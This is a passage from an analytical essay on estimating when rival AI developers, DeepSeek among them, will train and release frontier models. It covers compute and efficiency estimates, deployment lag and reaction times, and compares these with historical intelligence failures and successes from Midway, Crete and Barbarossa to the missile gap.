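The share of chips used for a final training run may be below the table's range. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. If a tenth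 of the research and development half goes to final runs, they use about 5% of a year's compute. If those runs were concentrated in 90 days, they would occupy a fifth of the chips, which is the bottom of the table's range, and each model's share would be smaller if there were several. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, since they keep chips busier than experiments do. Reducing the lower limit for the share to 5% widens the combined range from 8.5-fold to 25-fold, or two years.

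The durations may also be too short. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. The trend would reach nine months in about 2027. A nine-month run on the hypothetical rival's chips would reach 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

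Epoch's own error grades are sobering. For models that developers have already released, it gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, depending on how much the developer has disclosed. The 8.5-fold range above corresponds to the best of these grades. GPT-4, whose duration and hardware Epoch had to estimate from second-hand reports, gets the worst. There is a more accurate method, which counts the operations directly:

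training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter and token counts for several of their largest systems.

### A better model from a smaller run

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each new generation of GPT with roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, if it had followed this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than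 its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at coding and search.

OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, the later stage that teaches a text-predicting model to solve problems. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training so productive that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it didn't have time to run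 the experiments and gather the data this required when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but the extra money seems to have gone largely into experiments. Someone who knew exactly what chips the company had would therefore probably have forecast a bigger training run than the one it did.

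GPT-5 is also a reason to doubt the conversion of compute into years. The largest runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet Epoch found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than competitors' smaller ones. Epoch expected the old trend to resume with GPT-6, because post-training would soon be too expensive to keep growing so fast. Even if it resumes, "1.3 years of progress" means 1.3 years of growth in the largest runs, and a smaller run may still produce the better model.

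### Methods, data and borrowed knowledge

Better methods and data let a developer reach the same level of capability with less compute each year, but estimates of how much less vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of the yearly efficiency gain: 2.8 times from an older Epoch estimate (the compute needed halves every eight months), about three times from *The Price of Progress* (2025), and about four times from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on a single scale, gives a somewhat higher rate. The estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

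The figures differ so widely because few models have well-known compute and abilities, and because most studies assume that all developers are equally good at any given time. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, which rivals can't learn from published methods. Some gains depend on scale, so a rival with small runs would get less from the same idea. In one set of experiments, replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶.

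Forecasting when a trailing rival will match an existing model requires knowing how fast the compute needed to match it falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute with which any developer has reached a given level of capability, and finds that this minimum may fall 60-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of the compute used for the leader's current model would need 25 months to match that model if efficiency improves threefold a year, 12 months if it improves tenfold, and about 7 months if it improves 60-fold. The difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to harden its networks this year or next, but counting the rival's chips can't show which rate is right.

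If the hypothetical rival's methods have improved by anything from 2 to 50 times since outsiders last had a good look at them a year ago, that is a 25-fold range. Combined with the earlier 8.5-fold range for compute, it gives a total range of about 48-fold. That is only about one year of progress for a leader whose compute grows fivefold and whose methods improve tenfold each year, since together those gains make its training 50 times as effective.

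A rival can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one, sometimes without the owner's permission. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they cannot be getting all their answers from the leaders. Chip counts therefore remain useful, because a rival with few chips can run few experiments.

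Reinforcement learning also changes the calculation, because the model has to generate long attempts at each problem, and chips are much less efficient at generating text than at pre-training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for it. At 10%, the hypothetical run would use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²⁶ on the same chips over the same 90 days, though the resulting model may well be better.

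Finally, what a model can do depends on how much computing it gets after training. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a reasoning model may take ten seconds to give an answer that once took one, and that nobody else can use those chips in the meantime. A developer with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, or let each copy think for longer. So the chips that an analyst subtracts as "not used for training" still add to what the rival can do. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of test performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*.

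### What was known about DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

Most of what they needed to know was public. At the end of 2024 Heim told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls, and might also have some H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls. He said that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed that year, and he expected DeepSeek, among others, to find new ways of making models reason. DeepSeek had already put a preview of R1 online in November.

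It had also published its recipe. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, came out in December 2024. It stated that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) credits DeepSeek with Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, half of Heim's figure. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation even this smaller cluster could perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times what V3 needed. Anyone who had counted the chips could have known that DeepSeek was able to carry out a run of V3's size, but not how good a model DeepSeek could get from it.

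Other developers were less surprised. Shortly after R1's release, Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention a month earlier, and that Anthropic had noticed it. According to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, he judged that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. He told ChinaTalk that the new fact was the arrival of another competitor, and that people were overreacting. As the head of a rival company and an advocate of export controls, he had reasons to downplay the achievement, but the public record supports him on the timing.

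Nvidia's reported help to DeepSeek did stay hidden for another year. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House of Representatives' China committee, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help in getting more out of its H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he cited Nvidia's own records. Such help raises what each chip delivers without changing the number of chips.

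The V3 report gave investors a valuable warning, because anyone who read it in December could have sold Nvidia shares before they fell. It is harder to name a decision the American government would have made differently with a month's notice. The government had already extended its export controls to the H800 in October 2023.

### Models that outsiders cannot yet see

A forecast from compute predicts when training will end. Outsiders usually date a rival's progress by its releases, which come later. The deployment lag is the time between the end of training and release, when only the developer has access to the model. During this time, the developer tests the model, prepares to serve it to customers and perhaps uses it for its own research.

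For example, on 10 December 2025 Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a press report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. On 23 February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) added that the release could come as soon as the following week. If the official was right, the American government knew which chips DeepSeek had used and the likely training site before the model's release.

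Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over safety and national security concerns. The models were already publicly known, so the delay affected only who could use them. Rivals learn less when a developer keeps its models secret. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models that they were keeping private.

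Deployment lag distorts comparisons between rivals whenever they hold their models for different lengths of time:

true lead = lead between releases + leader's lag − follower's lag.

In June 2026, David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If he was comparing release dates, and American developers wait four months to release their best models while Chinese developers wait one, the true lead is nine to twelve months. If the delays are reversed, it is three to six months. Neither government can tell from public releases which case is true. The two cases differ by six months, about half of the roughly one-year uncertainty about compute. A hidden lead may also affect whether the rivals hold back or hurry.

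### Earlier build-ups

Governments have misjudged rivals by such margins before, and by much larger ones.

| Build-up | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts | 17 by spring 1912 (British Admiralty, 1909) | 9 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 500 by 1961 or 1962 (American intelligence, 1958) | About 4 launchers in September 1961 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Probably mid-1953 (CIA, 1948) | August 1949 |
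| German atomic bomb | Perhaps a year ahead of the American one (James Conant, 1942) | No bomb and no working reactor |

Before the First World War, navies measured their strength by their dreadnoughts, large battleships armed mainly with heavy guns. In 1908 and 1909 the Admiralty learned that Krupp, the German arms maker, was expanding its capacity to make guns and gun mountings, which took longer to build than the hulls, and that German shipyards had received some orders ahead of schedule. The reports were broadly true, but Germany did not use the extra capacity to finish its ships sooner. The Admiralty had assumed that it would, and an analyst makes the same kind of assumption by treating a full data centre as evidence of a training run.

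The British government had been arguing over whether to order four dreadnoughts that year or six. After a public scare, it ordered eight. A correction in 1909 might have saved about £8 million, the price of four ships. By the spring of 1912, when anyone could count the German fleet, it was much too late to cancel the extra ships. Yet good intelligence would have led the government to a decision it came to regret, because Britain was at war with Germany by 1914 and was glad of every ship. Winston Churchill, who had fought for the smaller number in 1909, conceded in his memoirs that events had proved him wrong on the larger question.

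The missile gap began with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957 on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence analysts estimated how many such missiles Soviet factories could produce and tended to assume the factories would produce that many. In June 1961 their main estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By then the United States had Corona, a satellite that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped its film back to Earth. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights. The early Soviet missiles were huge and needed large launch sites near railways, so analysts knew where to look. In September 1961, with more photographs, they reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

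President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, had already sped up the American missile programmes that spring. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the air force had wanted many more. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The same year President Johnson, who was fond of the space programme, said in an after-dinner remark in Tennessee that satellite photography alone was worth ten times what the whole programme had cost, because it had shown that America was building things it didn't need. The photographs came too late to stop much of the building, but they did remove the fear of a surprise attack by a superior force during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

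The Americans made the opposite error about the Soviet bomb and expected it too late. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, and American planners thought they had years before they would face a nuclear opponent. They let conventional forces shrink and relied on the atomic monopoly to make up for it. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Aircraft carrying paper filters revealed the test by catching radioactive dust. The Modern War Institute at West Point recounts that some senior officials did not believe the result, or did not want to, until they saw further evidence.

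Moscow had not announced the test, so without the filters Washington might have kept to its forecast for some time. The filters gave it proof within weeks, and Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb four months later. But his announcement also set the Soviet hydrogen-bomb project moving, which reduced the value of the time gained. The Modern War Institute doubts that AI will have an equivalent of the filters. A model that crosses an important threshold inside a company leaves nothing like the atmospheric debris of a bomb test for an aircraft to collect.

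The fear of a German bomb had greater consequences than any of these errors, because it was the main reason the United States began the Manhattan Project in earnest. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Conant, one of the project's leaders, reasoned in 1942 that they might be as much as a year ahead. That same year, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. British intelligence had largely worked this out by early 1944, but Groves wanted proof. An American mission called Alsos found it in November 1944, in the papers of a German physicist in Strasbourg.

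By then the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford had been built, and the United States was also at war with Japan. The news that Germany had given up on a bomb was reassuring, but the government changed nothing in its own bomb programme, so the intelligence had almost no value for the largest decision it concerned. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he heard the news, and his colleagues went on with the work.

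## From warning to action: decisions, reaction time and execution

A forecast of a rival's training run is useful only if there is a response worth making and the warning time is longer than the reaction time. Warning time starts when a usable report reaches someone who can act on it. Reaction time includes both agreeing on a response and carrying it out. If a report arrives six months before a rival's model, and ministers take two months to agree on a response that takes five months to carry out, the response will be a month late.

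Nobody knows a reaction time exactly in advance. Suppose the work takes between three and nine months, with every length equally likely. A government that acts at once on a six-month warning then has a 50% chance of finishing in time. In the earlier worked example, preparing costs 20 units and prevents a loss of 50, so the response is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 40% (0.4 × 50 = 20). The chance drops to 40% when 5.4 months are left, because (5.4 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.4. A government that deliberates for 18 days therefore loses the whole value of a six-month warning, even if the warning was certain to be right.

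### What six months is long enough for

Sabotage aside, a company or government that hears of a rival's large run has roughly five things it can do.

| Response | Reaction time in known cases | Is six months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Move existing compute | Days | Yes |
| Release a model early | About three weeks | Yes, if the model is nearly finished |
| Harden cyber defences | Two weeks to six months for known flaws | Partly |
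| Tighten export controls | 11 weeks to two years | Sometimes, but too late for most of the chips in the run |
| Build a data centre | 18–30 months, exceptionally four | Hardly ever |

A company can move compute quickly because the chips are already running. When OpenAI's image generator proved unexpectedly popular in March 2025, the company borrowed computing capacity from its researchers to keep the generator running, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told Bloomberg. The move apparently took only days. But taking chips from research delays the next model.

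The figure for early release also comes from OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI about two weeks later, and on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red did not explain the release date. Early release therefore takes about three weeks, and only a developer that already has a nearly finished model can use it.

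Cyber defence is the response that matters most to a government, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter export controls, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. But Anthropic sells the model, and one browser with a skilled team behind it is an easy case. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws and six months to fix older ones, even though the flaws were publicly known and attackers were already using them.

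Organisations can leave a known flaw open even when the repair is free. In March 2017 Microsoft published the update that would have stopped WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. The English health service's computer agency sent its hospitals and other organisations alerts in March and again in April. WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the update. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital and other health trusts, and that the victims could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures. Still, hardening a network makes it safer even if only half the holes are closed, whereas most other responses, such as building a data centre, bring no benefit until they are finished.

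A government can tighten export controls in a day once it has decided to. On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. That was 11 weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and officials had discussed the step for most of that time. The administration changed its mind in July. Acting against a particular buyer can take far longer. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 and restricted exports to it in November 2026.

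Controls also stop only chips that a rival has not yet received. If chips go into service three months after their sale and training takes another three, most of the chips for a model due in six months have already been sold, so a control imposed on the day of the warning would affect the model after that one.

Building a new data centre is the slowest response. It usually takes 21 to 33 months from the start of planning to a finished model, including three months of training, while even a rival's land permits give at most 33 months' notice. Anyone who wants to answer a rival's data centre with their own must therefore usually start when the permits appear, even though the rival's plans may still change. xAI says it set up the first 100,000 chips at its Colossus site in 122 days, but it moved into an existing factory and could get the chips.

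These figures suggest that the value of extra warning rises in steps. A month is enough to move chips or release a finished model. More time mostly allows better network defences, until there is enough to construct a building. Doubling the notice from six months to a year may therefore change few decisions, even if it takes analysts much more work. A defender also should not count on a pause between the end of the rival's training and deployment. Anthropic expects that a state with a new military capability from AI could field it "in weeks, not years". This forecast comes from an interested party, but it would be rash to plan on having years.

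### Midway

Wartime commanders with access to decrypted messages often knew the enemy's plans better than any analyst is likely to know a rival's AI programme. They varied greatly in how they used that knowledge.

In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read only parts of the main Japanese naval code. Those parts showed that a large force was about to attack a place the Japanese called AF. Rochefort believed that AF was Midway, an atoll with an American airfield about 1,300 miles northwest of Honolulu, but some analysts in Washington did not. So the garrison at Midway, on instructions sent by undersea cable, radioed in unencrypted English that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of fresh water.

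Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had not waited for this proof before he called the aircraft carriers *Enterprise* and *Hornet* back from the South Pacific. A third carrier, *Yorktown*, reached Pearl Harbor on 27 May with bomb damage that one admiral thought would take three months to repair. The yard patched it up in three days. All three carriers were northeast of Midway by the time the Japanese submarines meant to spot them were in position. The fast repair helped keep Nimitz's reaction time a few days shorter than his warning time.

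Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, predicted that the Japanese carriers would appear northwest of Midway at about six in the morning on 4 June. Layton wrote in his memoirs that Nimitz later told him he was only five minutes, five miles and five degrees out.

By then, codebreaking had done most of what it could. The Japanese had changed their code at the end of May, shutting the Americans out, and the Americans did not know that Admiral Yamamoto was at sea with a force of battleships. Intelligence also could not ensure that attacks would succeed. On the morning of the battle, aircraft from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers and hit nothing. The American carriers sent 41 torpedo planes, which also hit nothing, and all but a handful were lost. *Hornet*'s dive bombers never found the enemy.

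Wade McClusky, who led the dive bombers from *Enterprise*, found empty ocean where the Japanese should have been. He kept searching although he was running short of fuel, and noticed a lone destroyer that had stayed behind to hunt an American submarine and was hurrying back to the fleet. He followed its course. Dive bombers from *Yorktown* happened to arrive at the same time from another direction. Most of McClusky's pilots dived on one carrier, *Kaga*, by mistake, leaving *Akagi* untouched. Richard Best then broke off with two wingmen and put a single bomb through *Akagi*'s deck. Within minutes, three of the four Japanese carriers were burning beyond saving. American pilots bombed the fourth that afternoon.

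Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully argue in *Shattered Sword* (2005), a history of the battle that draws on Japanese records, that this was not only luck. They point out that the Americans were not hopelessly outnumbered at the point of battle. The Japanese carriers had about 250 aircraft, while the three American carriers had about 230 and Midway had more than a hundred. Nimitz had used the intelligence to bring about a fight on roughly equal terms that the Japanese did not expect. Without it, his carriers would probably have learned of the attack from the garrison's distress calls, and McClusky's guess would have had no chance to matter. But if McClusky had turned for home, as a careful man might have done with so little fuel, the Americans might have lost the battle despite excellent intelligence.

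### Crete

In May 1941 Major-General Bernard Freyberg, who had just taken command on Crete, received a summary of the German plan to seize the island from the air. It came from Ultra, the intelligence Britain obtained by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers at Bletchley Park. Freyberg knew the main targets, including the airfield at Maleme, and had a good idea of the date. He had about 40,000 men, including Greek troops. The Germans attacked with parachutists and gliders on 20 May and had captured the island by 1 June.

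The battle was decided at Maleme. The Germans suffered dreadful losses there on the first day, but the commander of the New Zealand battalion holding the hill above the airfield had lost touch with some of his companies and withdrew during the night. The next day German transport aircraft began landing fresh troops on the runway, some under fire, and the counter-attack came late and failed.

Antony Beevor, in *Crete: The Battle and the Resistance* (1991), blames Freyberg's reading of the intelligence. He argues that Freyberg was preoccupied with an invasion by sea, misunderstood an Ultra signal about a small convoy during the battle, and kept troops watching the coast when they should have been retaking the airfield. The intelligence itself had encouraged this preoccupation, because a British estimate of 16 May put the invasion force at 10,000 men by sea and up to 30,000 by air, well above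 the real numbers in both cases. The Royal Navy broke up the convoy on the night of 21 May, and no large force landed from the sea.

Freyberg's son Paul gave a different explanation in a biography the same year. He wrote that his father knew Maleme was in danger and wanted to reinforce it, but that his superior, General Wavell, forbade him to move troops on the basis of Ultra alone, in case the Germans guessed that the British were reading their signals. If so, the British lost the island because they were protecting their source. The evidence is chiefly what Freyberg told his son, and Beevor does not accept the explanation. It is easier to believe that a general who has been warned many times about secrecy may hesitate to make a conspicuous move even when nobody has forbidden it.

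The third account blames shortages rather than a blunder or a secret order. Many of the defenders had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons. They were short of artillery, lorries and, above all, radios, so commanders could not find out what was happening a few miles away. The last British fighter aircraft left the day before the attack, and German aircraft hit anything that moved in daylight. Three weeks' warning was too little time to make up for any of this.

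The explanations are compatible, and the shortage of radios was probably as important as any other factor in letting a local retreat decide the campaign. If the battalion at Maleme had stayed on its hill for another day, the defenders might have won the battle, and historians would then credit Ultra. The warning still helped. Because the defenders were expecting the parachutists, the Germans lost around 4,000 dead and missing, and Hitler never again ordered an airborne assault on that scale.

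### Barbarossa

Unlike Freyberg, who believed his intelligence, Stalin rejected the warnings he received a month later. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million men, a build-up too large to hide. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley counted 84 separate warnings to Moscow. They came from Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo, from border troops, and from Churchill, who had learned from Ultra that German armoured divisions were moving to Poland.

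Stalin had explanations for all of it. He thought that Britain, fighting alone, would try to drag him into the war, that Germany would not start a second front before it had finished the first, and that if Germany did want something, it would make demands and he could bargain. German deception reinforced these beliefs, and his subordinates had learned that contradicting him was dangerous. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, submitted a report that set out the evidence for an invasion quite accurately but concluded that rumours of war that spring were disinformation, perhaps British or German. On 17 June, when a source inside the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete, Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a disinformer.

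Stalin had some excuse for doubting the warnings, because earlier ones had named dates in April and May that passed without an attack. At least one of those warnings was probably right at the time, since Hitler originally meant to be ready by 15 May. Anyone who forecasts a rival's training run will face the same problem. If the developer postpones the run, the forecast looks like a false alarm, and its readers trust the next one less.

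Stalin at last agreed to put the border armies on alert, and the order left Moscow at about half past midnight, less than three hours before the Germans opened fire. It barred commanders from responding to provocation. Some units received it after the attack had begun. By noon, according to Soviet figures, the air force had lost 1,200 aircraft, most of them on the ground.

Dispersing those aircraft would have taken days, and Stalin had had months to do it. It is less clear how much an earlier alert would have helped the army, which was in the middle of a reorganisation and short of trained officers after Stalin's purges. Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, wrote in the 1960s that massing all the army's forces on the border might have led to a quicker defeat, because the Germans would have destroyed them there. Zhukov had his own reputation to protect, but his doubt illustrates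 how a timely warning can still lead to the wrong response, even when it is believed.

### Signals, noise and decision-makers

Historians of such disasters can usually find the warnings in the files, and in hindsight it is hard to see how anybody missed them. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why. She called a clue that points to a particular danger a signal, and competing or irrelevant clues noise. Before the Japanese attack of December 1941, American officials had many signs that Japan was about to go to war, but these pointed to Siberia, the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies as well as Hawaii. Afterwards everybody knew which signs to look for and could easily disregard the rest.

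Collecting more intelligence adds noise along with signals. An analyst who watches 20 of a rival's data centres, and has a 5% chance each month of mistaking ordinary work at any given one for the start of a large training run, would raise one false alarm a month on average. Even that 5% error rate would be very good for satellite images of cooling fans. If the rival starts one such run a year, the analyst would raise 12 false alarms for each true one. Doubling the number of sites without finding more real runs would increase that to 24.

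The historian David Kahn objected in 1991 that the Americans had collected too little intelligence before Pearl Harbor, rather than failing to pick out the right signals, as Wohlstetter had concluded. He argued that no intercepted message had ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and that the Americans had no spies in the Japanese leadership and no regular air patrols that might have found the fleet. His objection is strong for Pearl Harbor, but a lack of intelligence can't explain the Soviet surprise at Barbarossa, because Stalin had agents in the right German ministries.

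In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), Richard Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, decision-makers made the crucial mistakes most often, analysts sometimes, and collectors seldom. Leaders are busy, and they don't welcome evidence that their existing policies are failing. They also know, or believe they know, the adversary from their own experience, and the evidence is nearly always open to more than one reading.

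Betts did not think that reorganising the agencies would fix this, because each remedy has drawbacks. An agency that always reports the worst case soon loses its audience. If an official's job is to argue against the consensus, the dissent becomes a ritual. Leaders who respond to every warning waste resources on many false alarms, as Israel did when it partly mobilised in May 1973 and no war came. That October, Israel held off mobilising until the morning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack.

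The evidence Betts relies on is biased. Attacks called off because the defender was ready get little attention, so the known cases are mostly ones where warning failed. Among those failures, the ones with a warning in the files attract more attention. His claim is about the best-known failures, so it doesn't show that decision-makers ignore most good intelligence.

Erik Dahl tried to correct for this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by including successes such as Midway. He found that general warnings were common but rarely led to action. Leaders acted when a warning was precise enough for them to know what to do and they were already inclined to listen to the people who gave it. Nimitz had a place and a date for the Japanese attack, and a respected officer briefed him every day. This suggests that the estimates in earlier chapters, which date a rival's next model to within a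 year or so, would help with budgets and building plans but would seldom lead a government to act by a particular date. A report that training had started at a named site on a given date would be more likely to prompt action, but it is much harder to get.

### Did codebreaking shorten the war?

Single battles are a poor guide to the total value of intelligence because luck decides so many of them. F. H. Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park and later led the team that wrote the official history of British intelligence, tried to estimate that value for the whole European war. In a 1993 lecture at Cambridge, he judged that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and perhaps by as many as four.

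Hinsley estimated how long each campaign would have taken without Ultra, but did not claim that Ultra had won the war. Ultra let the Admiralty steer convoys around waiting submarines in the second half of 1941. A cipher change shut the codebreakers out for most of 1942, but after they regained access, Ultra helped to defeat the submarines in 1943. In the Mediterranean, it revealed the sailings of the ships that supplied Rommel's army. Hinsley thought that without Ultra, Rommel would probably have taken Egypt in 1942 and the Allies would have needed much longer to clear North Africa. He concluded that with the Atlantic still dangerous and shipping scarce, they could not have landed in Normandy until 1946 at the earliest, instead of June 1944, and he expected the fighting after that to be slower too.

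The individual steps are plausible, but the total is weaker because it assumes that nothing else would have changed to make up for the loss. The Soviet army was advancing from 1943 on and would not have waited two years for a landing in France. The United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Hinsley raised both points himself, and they make it hard to believe that the European war would have lasted until 1948 or 1949. His reasoning better supports a delay of perhaps two years to the Western Allies' own campaigns, with many more lives lost. Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project have the same problem, because the people who lost one source would have tried something else.

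The military historian John Keegan argues against such claims in *Intelligence in War* (2003). He holds that fighting decides wars, and that knowledge of the enemy helps only those with the strength and will to use it. Crete is his strongest example. At Midway, he stresses McClusky's decision and the luck that made it succeed. In the Atlantic, he counts intelligence as one of many factors, alongside escort ships, radar and the long-range aircraft that finally covered the middle of the ocean.

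Keegan is right that intelligence is never enough, but this does not tell us how much it adds. Intelligence and force can both be indispensable because their effects multiply. If a commander has a one-half chance of being in the right place and a one-half chance of winning there, he wins a quarter of the time. Intelligence that always puts him in the right place doubles that to one half, and so would forces strong enough to always win there. With no forces, even the best intelligence adds nothing, and this was roughly Freyberg's position in the air.

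Keegan's choice of material also favours his conclusion. He writes mainly about battles, but some of the best uses of foreknowledge avoid a fight altogether, as when a convoy sails around waiting submarines. Hinsley's method, which follows whole campaigns, therefore seems the better way to measure value, even if his total is too high. A company with few chips and no model in reserve is in a position closer to Freyberg's than to Nimitz's, and would probably gain more from spending its money on chips than on intelligence about its rivals.

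### Nvidia and Megaspeed

In 2026, American newspapers reported a case in which the intelligence seems to have reached top leaders in good time but changed very little. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and nearly everyone involved disputes some of it.

In *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported for the *New York Times* on 29 October that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a senior executive at Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power, including to the Chinese company Alibaba. Surveillance had revealed that she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. According to people briefed on the surveillance, officials told President Trump about it roughly a year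 before the article appeared, and he chose to do nothing. He was reportedly wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales, which were supporting the stock market, and of complicating trade relations with China.

Trump's own account differs. He said in November that he had heard of the allegations "not too long ago", and not before his May trip to China. But *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026) also quotes him as saying that somebody could have mentioned the matter and that it "didn't make much of an impact on me". Asked whether he wished he had acted sooner, he said he didn't think so. Later that week, *Despite denial, Trump was told on China trip about spying* (Haberman, Swan and colleagues) reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had told him aboard Air Force One on the way to Beijing. A White House official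 replied that such sources had no idea what they were talking about, according to CNN's report, carried by HeadTopics as *Trump was briefed on spy concerns about Nvidia CEO before China trip*.

The underlying claim is also in dispute. The Chinese embassy in Washington called it a groundless smear. Engadget's *Jensen Huang tells US lawmakers he didn't share sensitive information* reports that Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. He told two House committees on 1 December that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had ever given her confidential information, according to the same article. Alice Huang did not respond to the *New York Times*. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way.

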